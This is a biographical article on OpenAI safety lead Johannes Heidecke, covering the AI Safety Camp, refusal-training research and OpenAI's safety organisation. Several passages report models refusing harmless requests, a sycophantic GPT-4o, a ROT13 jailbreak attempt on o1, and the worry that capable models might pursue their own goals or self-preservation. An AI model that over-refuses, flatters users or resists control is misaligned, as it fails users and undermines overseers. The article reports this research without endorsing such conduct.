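# Johannes Heidecke's career: from AI Safety Camp to head of Safety Systems at OpenAI

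## Education and organising the AI Safety Camp, 2018 to 2021

Before working at OpenAI, Johannes Heidecke helped run the AI Safety Camp, a volunteer programme for people trying to get into AI safety. He worked on the safety of OpenAI's models from 2021 until July 2026, when he told staff that he was leaving. From 2024 he was head of Safety Systems, the OpenAI organisation that works on guardrails and safety evaluations. The 2021 date comes from his LinkedIn profile, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, and the 2024 date comes from WIRED.

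A few terms come up throughout his career. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. This is hard partly because a modern system's behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written line by line. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different outputs, and training makes the kinds that earn higher rewards more common. In a game, the reward can be the score. A language model's answers have no built-in score, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a number. They typically train it on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and any mistakes in it can pass into the language model's behaviour. A refusal is when a model declines a request because the request breaks a safety rule, for example by asking how to make a nerve agent.

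The public record does not show where Heidecke studied or what work he did between the spring of 2019 and 2021. The Singapore Conference on AI's contributor profile, *Johannes Heidecke* (2025), lists only his name and his OpenAI title.

### The AI Safety Camp

Remmelt Ellen (2018) wrote in *Proposal for the AI Safety Research Camp* that few experts were available to train people who wanted to do AI safety research. He and his five fellow organisers therefore proposed a camp that would take much less of an expert's time than the years spent supervising a PhD student. An expert would meet a team for one or two sessions of a few hours while it chose its research question, and spend about as long at the end commenting on a draft. In between, the newcomers would rely on one another. Ellen accepted that this would push teams towards incremental work, such as a question left open by a recent paper,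 because a small group with little supervision and little time needs a problem it can finish.

Heidecke was not one of the six. The idea came from Linda Linsefors, a physicist who had been looking for people to do safety research with. The first camp took place on Gran Canaria in April 2018. By her account, most of the organisers were exhausted afterwards, and some of the participants took over the next camp together with a Czech group from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. She did not name those participants, so it is unclear whether Heidecke had been at the first camp.

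The second camp was held in and near Prague and was free to attend. Applicants had an interview. Those who got in proposed research topics, discussed them on calls and voted, then formed teams of three to five around the popular ones. The teams spent seven weeks preparing online, reading the literature and narrowing down their questions. Everyone then met for ten days, from 4 to 14 October 2018, at a house in the Czech countryside. Each team was expected to produce a research paper, a long blog post or a public code repository.

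On Gran Canaria, for example, Linsefors's timetable shows that teams did research for two days and presented their ideas on the fourth. The fifth and sixth days included sessions in which people helped each other with obstacles in their work, and the seventh was a day off. Teams then worked for three more days before the final presentations. The camp had few if any lectures and no teachers.

The shortage of experts affected the camp too. Many senior researchers were slow to answer the first organisers' emails. Writing to them after the teams had chosen their topics risked getting answers too late, but writing earlier risked contacting people who knew little about those topics. The Prague camp only partly fixed this. One team there got detailed comments from three advisers, but another participant had expected more help from senior researchers.

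### The 2019 grant

The best evidence for Heidecke's own part is the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), in which the fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, explained its latest grants and printed excerpts from the applications. "I was the main organizer for the second camp," Heidecke wrote. He was advising the core team and raising money for the third camp, due to take place near Madrid that April. He made much the same case for the camp as Ellen, arguing that many talented people wanted to work on alignment and established researchers had no time to supervise them all. He planned to judge the camp by tracking what the teams published and sending participants questionnaires, both straight afterwards and at intervals.

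The fund gave $25,000, one of the smaller awards in a round of $875,150. That was still not small for an event of this kind, since the whole Gran Canaria camp had cost €11,572, excluding some expenses the organisers paid themselves.

Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, had heard broadly good things from past participants. He liked the technical approach the camp encouraged, which emphasised rigorous reasoning and clear explanation. He also thought that people in Europe had too few opportunities to work on alignment, and that the cost was low compared with the likely benefit. But he did not know any of the organisers very well, so the grant is better evidence of the camp's reputation in early 2019 than of Heidecke's abilities.

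Habryka wrote about as much on his worries as on his reasons for the grant. He was not sure he had seen significant results from earlier camps, but said he might have missed them because he had lost touch with the European community. He saw the lack of alternatives in Europe as both a reason for the grant and a risk, because if the camp became the main place for alignment work there and its quality was poor, the damage could last. His biggest fear was a serious conflict between people living together for more than a week, since the reviews he had read suggested that conflict had already hurt many participants. Nicole Ross, who had considered the same application for another grant programme, was concerned about harassment at a residential event and about a bad experience putting very talented people off the whole field. Habryka still called the grant "a good bet", but he wanted to talk to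 the organisers a fair bit more before recommending a renewal.

When the Prague camp was recruiting, at least one person raised a more basic objection, asking why charitable donors should pay for a camp when universities already pay PhD students to learn research under a supervisor. Supporters replied that universities did not yet take the subject seriously enough, and that applying for public grants would take a few volunteers more time than the money was worth. Nobody in the exchange had data, and it remained unclear what participants would have done without the camp.

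Twenty-one participants filled in the feedback form after Prague, the camp that Heidecke ran, and rated it 4.76 out of 5 on average. They gave the ten-day stay 4.48, but the online preparation phase only 3.33, and the way research topics came about during that phase 3.19. Several wanted more structure, such as regular check-ins or a rule that a team must have a precise question before anyone joins it. One wrote that it was hard to do mathematics over the internet.

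The Prague form's account of conflict is less alarming than Habryka's summary. A few participants had teammates who contributed little or were hard to talk to, and one had to share a room with someone who had abandoned their joint project. However, the organisers left out or toned down some answers about difficult participants to protect people's privacy, so the public version of the form probably understates the problem. Linsefors reported that everyone had got along well on Gran Canaria.

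Habryka also asked whether the camps led to anything, which high ratings at the end of an enjoyable ten days cannot show. There is now somewhat more evidence. The Prague teams produced several blog posts and pieces of software, a journal article on AI policymaking, and a workshop paper on how an AI system might detect that its reward signal has gone wrong. In a later appeal on Manifund, a fundraising site for charitable projects, the organisers listed both papers among the camp's successes and said that projects begun at its various editions had gone on to receive $1.4 million in grants. The best-known paper on their list, on AI systems that learn the wrong goal, came from the fifth camp, and there is no evidence that Heidecke was still involved by then. The grant figure is also the organisers' own, and many participants had already decided on a career in AI safety before they came. The camp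 seems to have been a decent place to start, but it is unclear how many researchers the field gained from it.

### IRL Benchmark

Heidecke also did research at the camp he was running. He and his teammates Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Anton Osika, Max Daniel and Sayan Sarkar wrote IRL Benchmark, software for testing methods of inverse reinforcement learning.

Inverse reinforcement learning observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward they seem to be pursuing, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example of where this is useful, since most adults can drive but hardly anyone could write down a formula for good driving. The method is attractive for alignment because a machine might learn what people want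 by watching them.

The difficulty is that the same behaviour can have many explanations. Suppose a woman has to cross a frozen lake with holes in the ice. The direct route takes 4 steps, 2 of them beside a hole. The detour takes 6 steps and avoids the holes, and she takes the detour. If every step costs her *a*, and a step beside a hole costs an extra *b*, the direct route costs 4*a* + 2*b* and the detour costs 6*a*. An observer can conclude only that *b* is at least as large as *a*. If *a* is 1, *b* could be 2 or 50, and she would take the detour either way. On another lake, where the detour is 10 steps longer, she should go straight across if *b* is 2 but go round if *b* is 50. A machine that guessed 2 when the true value was 50 would copy her route on the first lake but choose the wrong one on the second.

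This is a general problem. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour. Gleave and Toyer point out that some differences between these functions are harmless. For example, doubling every cost doesn't change the best route. Other differences matter only in situations the expert never demonstrated, so they are hard to catch.

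*irl-benchmark*, by Garriga-Alonso, Osika and colleagues, includes four methods for dealing with this. Two are versions of apprenticeship learning, in which the machine looks for behaviour with the same average totals as the expert's (on the lake, the number of steps and the number of steps beside a hole). If the totals match and the true reward is a weighted sum of them, the machine does exactly as well as the expert, even if the weights are unknown. The two versions differ in how they choose the next reward to try. One solves an optimisation problem to find the reward that best separates the expert from the machine's attempts so far, and the other uses a simpler geometric calculation.

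The third method, maximum entropy, also matches the totals, but from all the behaviour that would do so it picks the most random. The probability of a route then grows exponentially with its reward:

P(route) ∝ exp(reward of the route)

When *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, the detour costs 6 and the direct route costs 8. If those are the only two routes, the walker takes the detour e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the direct route, or about 88% of the time. If *b* were 50, she would almost never take the direct route, so an observer who sees her lapse and take it one time in eight can rule out that value.

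Maximum causal entropy, the fourth method, corrects a flaw in the third. Gleave and Toyer explain that when actions have uncertain results, plain maximum entropy is biased towards risky actions, because it favours randomness of any kind, including randomness from chance. The causal version counts only the randomness in the choices. This mattered for the team's software because both of its test environments were versions of FrozenLake, a toy problem much like the example above, set on a small grid where the ice is slippery by default and a step can end in the wrong square.

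One script generated the expert's behaviour and another showed the parts working together. The team wanted other researchers to add their own methods and environments. Its members complained in the IRL Benchmark documentation that published results were hard to reproduce, often because the expert demonstrations were missing, and that "no one is really sure what the state of the art currently is".

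Their software did not settle that. The project's front page has an empty metrics section and gives no scores for the four methods, and the documentation still contains a note to add more. That is about what one would expect from five people with seven weeks of part-time preparation and ten days together, one of whom was also running the event. The code is under Heidecke's account, but this does not show how much of it he wrote. There was a need for such software. Four years later, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) released *imitation*, a library with three inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which they had checked against earlier published results, and automated tests covering 98% of the code.

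## Joining OpenAI and training models to refuse

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, according to WIRED. It is unclear what other titles he held before he took over Safety Systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* credits him with work on alignment, rule-based rewards (a training method explained below) and tests for dangerous capabilities, but gives no dates.

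His papers fill in part of the gap. CSAuthors, a database of computer science publications, lists 14 entries under his name from 2022 to 2025, two of them for the same paper. One entry is from 2022 and none are from 2023. Author lists are weak evidence of what a person did, because a listed author may have done anything from writing the code to managing the team. The order of the names shows little unless the paper states who contributed what.

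*Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained to turn a piece of text or code into a long list of numbers. A search program can compare these lists to find passages with similar meanings. The paper is not about refusals. Heidecke, then a safety analyst, is eleventh of 25 authors, and his place in the list does not show what he contributed.

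### Harmful requests, harmless requests and tone

By 2024 Heidecke was publishing research on refusals. A chatbot has to refuse requests for malware or bomb instructions but still answer the many requests that only sound bad, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. One OpenAI research model, for example, apologised and said it couldn't assist when asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

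*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), on which Heidecke is third of ten authors, distinguishes two kinds of refusal. It calls for a hard refusal to a request like the one for bomb instructions, meaning that the model apologizes briefly and says it can't help, without lecturing. Someone asking for a way to kill themselves should get a soft refusal, in which the model still withholds the method but acknowledges how the person feels and gently encourages them to seek help.

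Mu and colleagues tried the usual method, which is to train a reward model on people's ratings. Their annotators knew OpenAI's rules and had been labelling similar requests for months. They collected four answers to each request and rated each answer from 1 to 7. The first model trained this way refused every harmless request in the test set.

The cause was that too few harmless requests in the data came with a refusal marked as bad. The researchers had asked for varied answers but had not said how often to include such a refusal, and only a third of the harmless requests had one. Refusals in the data were therefore marked as good three times as often as they were marked as bad, and the reward model scored an unnecessary refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. Safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but that was enough to cause the problem. The researchers had to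 insert bad refusals by hand, from a list of about 50, before they had a usable model.

Other problems were harder to foresee. When rating answers to self-harm requests, some annotators preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. Whenever the rules change, some old ratings also become wrong and people have to redo them.

### Rule-based rewards

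Mu and colleagues instead wrote the rules down and had a language model check each answer against them during training. They found that the model was much better at answering narrow yes-or-no questions than at grading an answer against a whole policy. So they broke the policy into propositions, short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user's request or values" and "contains disallowed content".

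A second model, the grader, reads the request and the answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Written rules then rank the combinations of propositions. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, a plain refusal ranks above a judgemental one, and both rank above an answer that contains the harmful content.

The remaining step is to turn the probabilities into a reward. The formula is a weighted sum, added to the score from an ordinary reward model that people had trained for helpfulness alone:

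R_total(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + w₂φ₂(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

Here *p* is the request, *c* is the answer and R_rm is the ordinary score. Each φ is a number from the grader, usually the probability that one proposition is true, and each *w* is its weight. Hard refusals used 20 such numbers, 15 for single propositions and 5 for broader classes, such as "ideal".

To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 requests. For a bomb request these would be one good refusal, two refusals with faults and one answer containing the instructions. The rules already said which was better, so nobody had to rank them. For each pair, the fitting procedure charges a penalty:

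penalty = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

The penalty is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. A laptop can adjust the weights to minimize the average penalty in a couple of minutes.

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and there are only three propositions. Their weights, invented for this example, are +2 for "refuses", −2 for "judgemental" and −3 for "disallowed content".

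| Answer | Ordinary score | Refuses | Judgemental | Disallowed | Rule-based part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Refusal with a scolding | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 − 1.8 = 0 | 1.2 |
| Bomb instructions | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | −1.5 |

The ordinary score alone ranks the instructions highest and the polite refusal lowest. With all the weights at zero, the three pairs would incur penalties of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.3. With the weights above, the order is right and every gap is larger than 1, so there is no penalty. Reinforcement learning then makes answers like the polite refusal more common.

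The researchers still labelled 518 answers by hand to check the grader and improve its instructions. The grader also had to be a large model. The largest one they tried was right about 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest 43.8%.

### Comparison with human ratings

Mu and colleagues trained three versions of a model comparable in size to GPT-4. One learned only to be helpful, one also learned from the repaired human safety ratings, and one used rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team then judged the answers without knowing which model produced them.

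| Training | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Training on human ratings produced the safest model, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests. Rule-based rewards cut that to 3% but let through a little disallowed content. The F1 score combines the percentage of responses free of disallowed content, *a*, and the percentage of harmless requests not refused, *b*, as 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), so a model scores poorly if either is low.

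Whether the rule-based model was the best depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. F1 treats them alike, and by that measure a model with no safety training beat the one trained on human safety ratings. Few people would rank the models that way if the harmful answers were about weapons. The safety scores are also somewhat inflated, because only 70 of the 353 requests in this test called for a hard refusal. On 790 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, all flagged as unsafe by a filter, the rule-based model gave disallowed content about 4% of the time, against 0.2% for the model trained on human ratings and 31% for the helpful-only model. These figures come from an automated check that reused the propositions from training, so some of the grader's mistakes could have affected both the training and the figures.

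On a smaller model, the team added the rules on top of the reward model trained on human ratings. Over-refusals fell by about 16 percentage points, and scores on four general tests of ability stayed about the same. This was probably the result that mattered most to a company with existing models, because it meant the team could repair a flawed reward model without collecting the ratings again.

Mu and colleagues acknowledged that the method suits behaviour people can spell out. Propositions describing a good essay would be harder to write. Using a model as the grader also reduces human supervision, and any bias in the grader can spread to the model it trains. Their policy was a simplified example covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, so the figures do not describe how ChatGPT behaved at the time. The paper has no contributions statement, so Heidecke's share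 of the work is unknown.

### Deliberative alignment

With rule-based rewards, only the grader sees the rules, so the model in training has to infer them from which answers earn more reward. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, published in December 2024, describes a method that teaches the model the text of the rules. Heidecke is thirteenth of the paper's 15 authors.

The method depends on a newer kind of model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o-series, which began with o1, works this way. OpenAI argued that earlier models failed partly because they had to respond at once, even to complicated requests, and partly because they had to infer the rules from examples.

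Training has two stages. The first begins with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety training. For each request, the researchers put the rules for its category, such as self-harm, into the instructions the model receives beforehand. The model reasons about the rules and answers. A judge model that also has the rules filters out poor examples. The researchers then delete the rules from the instructions and train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. Since the reasoning still refers to the rules, the model learns to recall them without being given them.

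In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests and a judge with access to the rules supplies the reward. No person writes or labels the answers in either stage. The paper's introduction, reprinted with a Chinese translation in *LLMs之o3*, gives a reason for this beyond cost, which is that fewer people are qualified to label models' answers as the models become more capable.

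In OpenAI's example, a user wrote a request in ROT13, a code that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and told o1 to respond without printing the decoded text. The user wanted an untraceable way to take payments for a porn site, so that the police couldn't find the owner. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message and noted that running such a site might be legal. It then identified the part about evading the police as a request for help with wrongdoing, recognised the code as a trick, and refused in one sentence.

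OpenAI compared o1 with its own GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. One test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and another used harmless questions with alarming words. None of the other models matched o1 on both tests. This was more impressive than a gain on either test alone, since a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything. But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison does not show how much deliberative alignment contributed. The paper's experiments with parts of the method removed are better evidence of its contribution. They indicated that the first stage gave the model a strong starting point and the second refined its reasoning.

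A larger limit, according to the paper, is that the encouraging trend "may not persist indefinitely", because a more capable model might develop its own goals, or seek resources and self-preservation as a means to the goals people gave it. Teaching a model the rules may not prevent either.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, pressed this point much harder. He thought the method worked well for getting a model to follow a content policy, and better than he had expected, but he worried about relying on it as the main way to align more capable systems. Models both generate and judge the training examples, so an early mistake could grow with no person to catch it. If the system had the wrong aims, he argued, reasoning carefully about the rules would only make it better at pursuing them. He also noted that the jailbreaks in the tests dated from before models reasoned about their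 rules, and that people would design new ones. OpenAI had not presented the method as a complete answer, so much of the time he was objecting to a use that the paper does not defend. His objections are still a fair reason to be cautious about the refusal scores.

One of his readers raised the more practical problem of what a model should do when an answer has only a small chance of causing a harm that a rule forbids.

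### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI had changed its approach to that problem by August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gave the example of two prompts that both asked what battery, wiring and current were needed to set off a firework material from a distance. OpenAI had used deliberative alignment to train o3 to refuse, but the model gave a full answer to the prompt written as a dry technical problem. It refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

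Yuan and colleagues blamed the choice between complying and refusing, which makes the model guess what the user intends. In much of biology and computer security, a student and an attacker can ask the same question. Under safe completion, the response depends instead on how much harm it could do. The model can answer in full, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something safer.

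The new method kept the two stages of deliberative alignment but changed the reward to a product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1 and are multiplied together. To take invented numbers again, full firing instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a product of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a product of 0.1. A refusal that directs the user to fireworks standards and the manufacturer's data, which is roughly how GPT-5 answered the technical version of the question, might score 0.6 and 1, for a product of 0.6. Rule-based rewards used a sum, so a high enough ordinary score could outweigh a penalty for harmful content. Multiplying prevents this, because an answer that scores 0 for safety gets 0 overall, however helpful it is.

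The new method reversed one of the old rules. In the 2024 experiments, an ideal hard refusal contained only an apology and a refusal, and offering other useful information counted against it. By 2025, such an offer could earn most of the reward. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing, so a question about car thieves' tactics could get a broad overview of well-known methods. The model would still refuse a user who announced a plan to hurt someone, even if the information was otherwise allowed.

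Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT use. They compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training. The safe-completion version was safer on requests that could serve either a good or a bad purpose, and about as safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones. Its answers were also more helpful, and its remaining failures were less serious. o3 and GPT-5 differed in a similar way, but they also differed in many other respects.

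Heidecke is not among the seven authors. Three of them, Alec Helyar, Andrea Vallone and Alex Beutel, had written both of the earlier papers with him, and he was running Safety Systems when this one came out. He therefore probably knew the work well, though these facts don't make it likely that he designed it.

Other researchers have since taken up the idea. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that tries to make safe answers informative instead of training bare refusals. Its own method adds explanations and alternatives without changing what a model will and won't do. It is less clear how far OpenAI changed its training again for its 2026 models.

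### Other papers

CSAuthors also lists Heidecke as an author of several papers on other subjects. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) is about training models to prioritize instructions from more trusted sources, so that a user can't simply override the instructions of the company that built the chatbot. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examines whether a chatbot treats its users differently because of who they are.

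Three of the papers from 2025 measure what models can do. *HealthBench* tests how they answer health questions, *PaperBench* tests whether they can reproduce published AI research, and *SWE-Lancer* tests them on real freelance programming jobs worth $1 million in total. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, is closer to alignment research. It examines the inside of models to find out why training them on a narrow kind of bad answer can make them behave badly in general. Heidecke was in charge of Safety Systems by then, so he may have supervised some of this research rather than done it himself.

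## Running Safety Systems, 2024 to 2026

Heidecke succeeded Lilian Weng as head of Safety Systems in 2024, but the exact date is unclear. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, wrote that Heidecke took over after Weng left. According to *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*, she announced that she would leave on 15 November. If Heidecke started then, he had held the job for just under 20 months when he told staff he was leaving, but The Next Web reports two years.

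Weng may have handed over Safety Systems before she left the company. A Business Insider profile by Rafieyan, *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*, gave her that broader title while she was still there, and the report of her exit said she had "recently" led the safety systems team. If Heidecke took over when she moved up, The Next Web's figure of two years could be about right. Otherwise, it was probably rounded up. Heidecke had the job by April 2025, when the Singapore Conference on AI listed him as head of Safety Systems among its contributors.

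He had appeared in public for OpenAI before that, on a panel at the Technical University of Munich in May 2023 with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Reinhard Heckel, a professor of machine learning. Nolan's *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* (2025) includes a photograph of the panel. The caption gives Heidecke's title as head of safety systems, which he held when the article came out but not at the time of the panel.

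### What the job covered

Safety Systems was one of several groups at OpenAI that worked on safety. In the undated news item *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, described how the groups divided the work. The table adds the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, and the leaders whose names are known.

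| Group | Work | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Guardrails and safety evaluations | Weng, then Heidecke from 2024 |
| Preparedness | The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for severe risks | Aleksander Mądry until July 2024, then Joaquin Quiñonero Candela until about March 2025 |
| Alignment | Training models to "align with human values" | Mia Glaese, by July 2026 |
| Model policy | The Model Spec, a document on how models should behave | Andrea Vallone, until the end of 2025 |
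| Safety Advisory Group | Advice on whether a model's safeguards are good enough | Sandhini Agarwal, from about February 2025 |

Kolter also mentioned teams that carry out investigations. Another team, Mission Alignment, ran for 16 months under Joshua Achiam until OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, according to The Next Web.

Preparedness changed hands most often. When Mądry moved to a research project in July 2024, he handed his duties to Candela and Weng, as Robson reported in *OpenAI safety leader switches duties to work on "very important research project"* (2024). It is unclear whether Heidecke inherited Weng's share. Candela stepped down in spring 2025 to become what he called an "intern" on a healthcare team. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that the company had spread preparedness work across several teams, including ones for evaluations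 and safety mitigations. Safety Systems worked on both, so some of the preparedness work probably came to Heidecke. OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness in February 2026.

It is also unclear whom Heidecke reported to. Zeff's article names the manager of the safety teams after the July 2026 reorganisation, but not their manager before it.

Heidecke did not have the final say on releasing a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the decision and can do so without waiting for the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

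Under the framework, a "safety organization leader" also oversees the procedure with the group. This may well have been Heidecke, but the document doesn't name the leader. The spokesperson told Obsolete that Agarwal was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards a model needed. So Heidecke seems to have been responsible for much of the testing and many of the safeguards, while others judged whether they were good enough. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, the same month Heidecke announced his own exit, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

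OpenAI's safety testing drew criticism early in his tenure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut testing time from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that this description was not very fair and that the company's practices were still rigorous. That month OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available.

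Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was happy overall to see the new framework, but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models with extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. The omission mattered because extra training can bring out abilities that the ordinary version doesn't show. Obsolete's account of the dispute does not mention Heidecke, and it is hard to tell how much control he had over the testing schedule. One former employee told the newsletter that even inside OpenAI it was difficult to find out what the company had promised and who was working on it.

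### The biology warning of June 2025

In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Heidecke said OpenAI expected "some of the successors of our o3 (reasoning model)" to reach High capability in biology, though the company gave no date.

The Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of AI capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In biology and chemistry, a model has High capability if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. A novice here means someone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, so Nolan's summary, which referred to people with no scientific background, was slightly overstated.

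The next level up is Critical, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI says it would halt development at that point until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Heidecke told Axios that the world had not reached that point yet. He was more worried about people reproducing things that experts already knew well.

For a High model, the framework requires protection against theft while OpenAI is developing it, and safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on the day of the Axios interview, explained what the company had in mind:

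- The model refuses openly harmful requests and answers ambiguous ones only in general terms.
- Automated monitors look for suspicious biological activity and block unsafe answers. Other automated systems then review the case and pass it to a person if necessary.
- OpenAI can suspend the user's account and, in the worst cases, tell the police.
- Outside testers try to defeat all of this. People who are good at breaking safeguards often can't tell whether an answer about biology is dangerous, and biologists often don't know how to break safeguards, so OpenAI put some of them in pairs.

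Early versions of these measures were already running on o3, which OpenAI considered to be below High.

Heidecke said that neither 99% nor "one in 100,000 performance" would be sufficient for the systems that detect and prevent misuse, and that OpenAI needed "near perfection". Out of a hypothetical million attempts to get dangerous help, a system that stopped 99% would let 10,000 through, and one that failed once in 100,000 would let 10 through. So he also wanted people to catch what the automated systems missed, quickly enough to prevent the harm.

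His prediction was largely correct for the next releases. A month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for users. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product the company classified as High for biological risk. It belonged to the same family of models as o3. GPT-5 followed on 7 August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that release, lists the reasoning version of GPT-5 as o3's successor and treats it as High too.

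Heidecke had said that the models would "hit that level", but OpenAI did not establish that they had. In both cases it wrote that it was taking a precaution and had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the report on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several improvements that each looked small could together push a model over it. Seven outside experts who tried the agent thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skill and judgement.

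His prediction was also partly about a decision his own company would make. OpenAI runs some of its dangerous-capability tests while a model is still in training, so he may well have seen early results for the models he was talking about. The interview is better evidence that OpenAI gave advance notice than that Heidecke was unusually good at forecasting.

Treating the models as High without proof seems reasonable given the size of the possible harm, but it means students and scientists get less detailed answers to legitimate questions. Heidecke had faced much the same trade-off in his research on refusals. OpenAI accepted that its default for the general public would err on the side of caution, and said it was working on fuller access for institutions it had vetted.

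The new classification also made Safety Systems' work more important. Until then, OpenAI could argue that its models were safe to release because they weren't capable enough to cause severe harm even without safeguards. From ChatGPT agent onwards, it had to show that the safeguards worked.

Cybersecurity risk also rose. ChatGPT agent had been below High for cybersecurity, but by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though every new model might reach that level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main reason was the models' ability to work for long periods. In August 2026, just after Heidecke announced he was leaving, OpenAI was treating new versions of GPT-5.6 as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

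### ChatGPT and users in crisis

While OpenAI was preparing for biological attacks that might never happen, large numbers of people in distress were already talking to ChatGPT. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million users a week, as Çelebi reported in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), this comes to at least 1.2 million people:

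800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

heise online's *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions* described the 0.15% as a share of conversations instead. That would be a different number, because one person can have many conversations in a week. Either way, the figure measures signs in what people typed. It does not show how many were in immediate danger, or whether ChatGPT had made anyone's condition better or worse.

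Two months earlier, OpenAI had written in the GPT-5 report that emotional dependency and distress were hard to measure, partly because they were important but apparently rare. The October figure of 0.15% is consistent with that, though at ChatGPT's size it is still more than a million people.

The company had also been trying to make its models less sycophantic, or less likely to flatter users and agree with them. Earlier in 2025 it had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o for being too sycophantic. In early trials with real users, GPT-5's fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. A chatbot that agrees too readily could encourage a delusion or a dangerous plan in someone in crisis.

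On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better and direct people towards professional care. More than 170 mental health experts had helped, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The Decoder reported how often the answers followed OpenAI's rules before and after the change. The last column shows the fall in the share of answers that broke the rules.

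| Subject | Before | After | Fall in rule-breaking answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional dependency | 50% | 97% | 94% |

The old model had done best on suicide, and the new model improved least there. About one in eleven of its answers still broke the rules. The test used about 1,000 difficult conversations rather than a sample of ordinary ones, so the result does not mean that one in eleven of the 1.2 million people got a bad answer.

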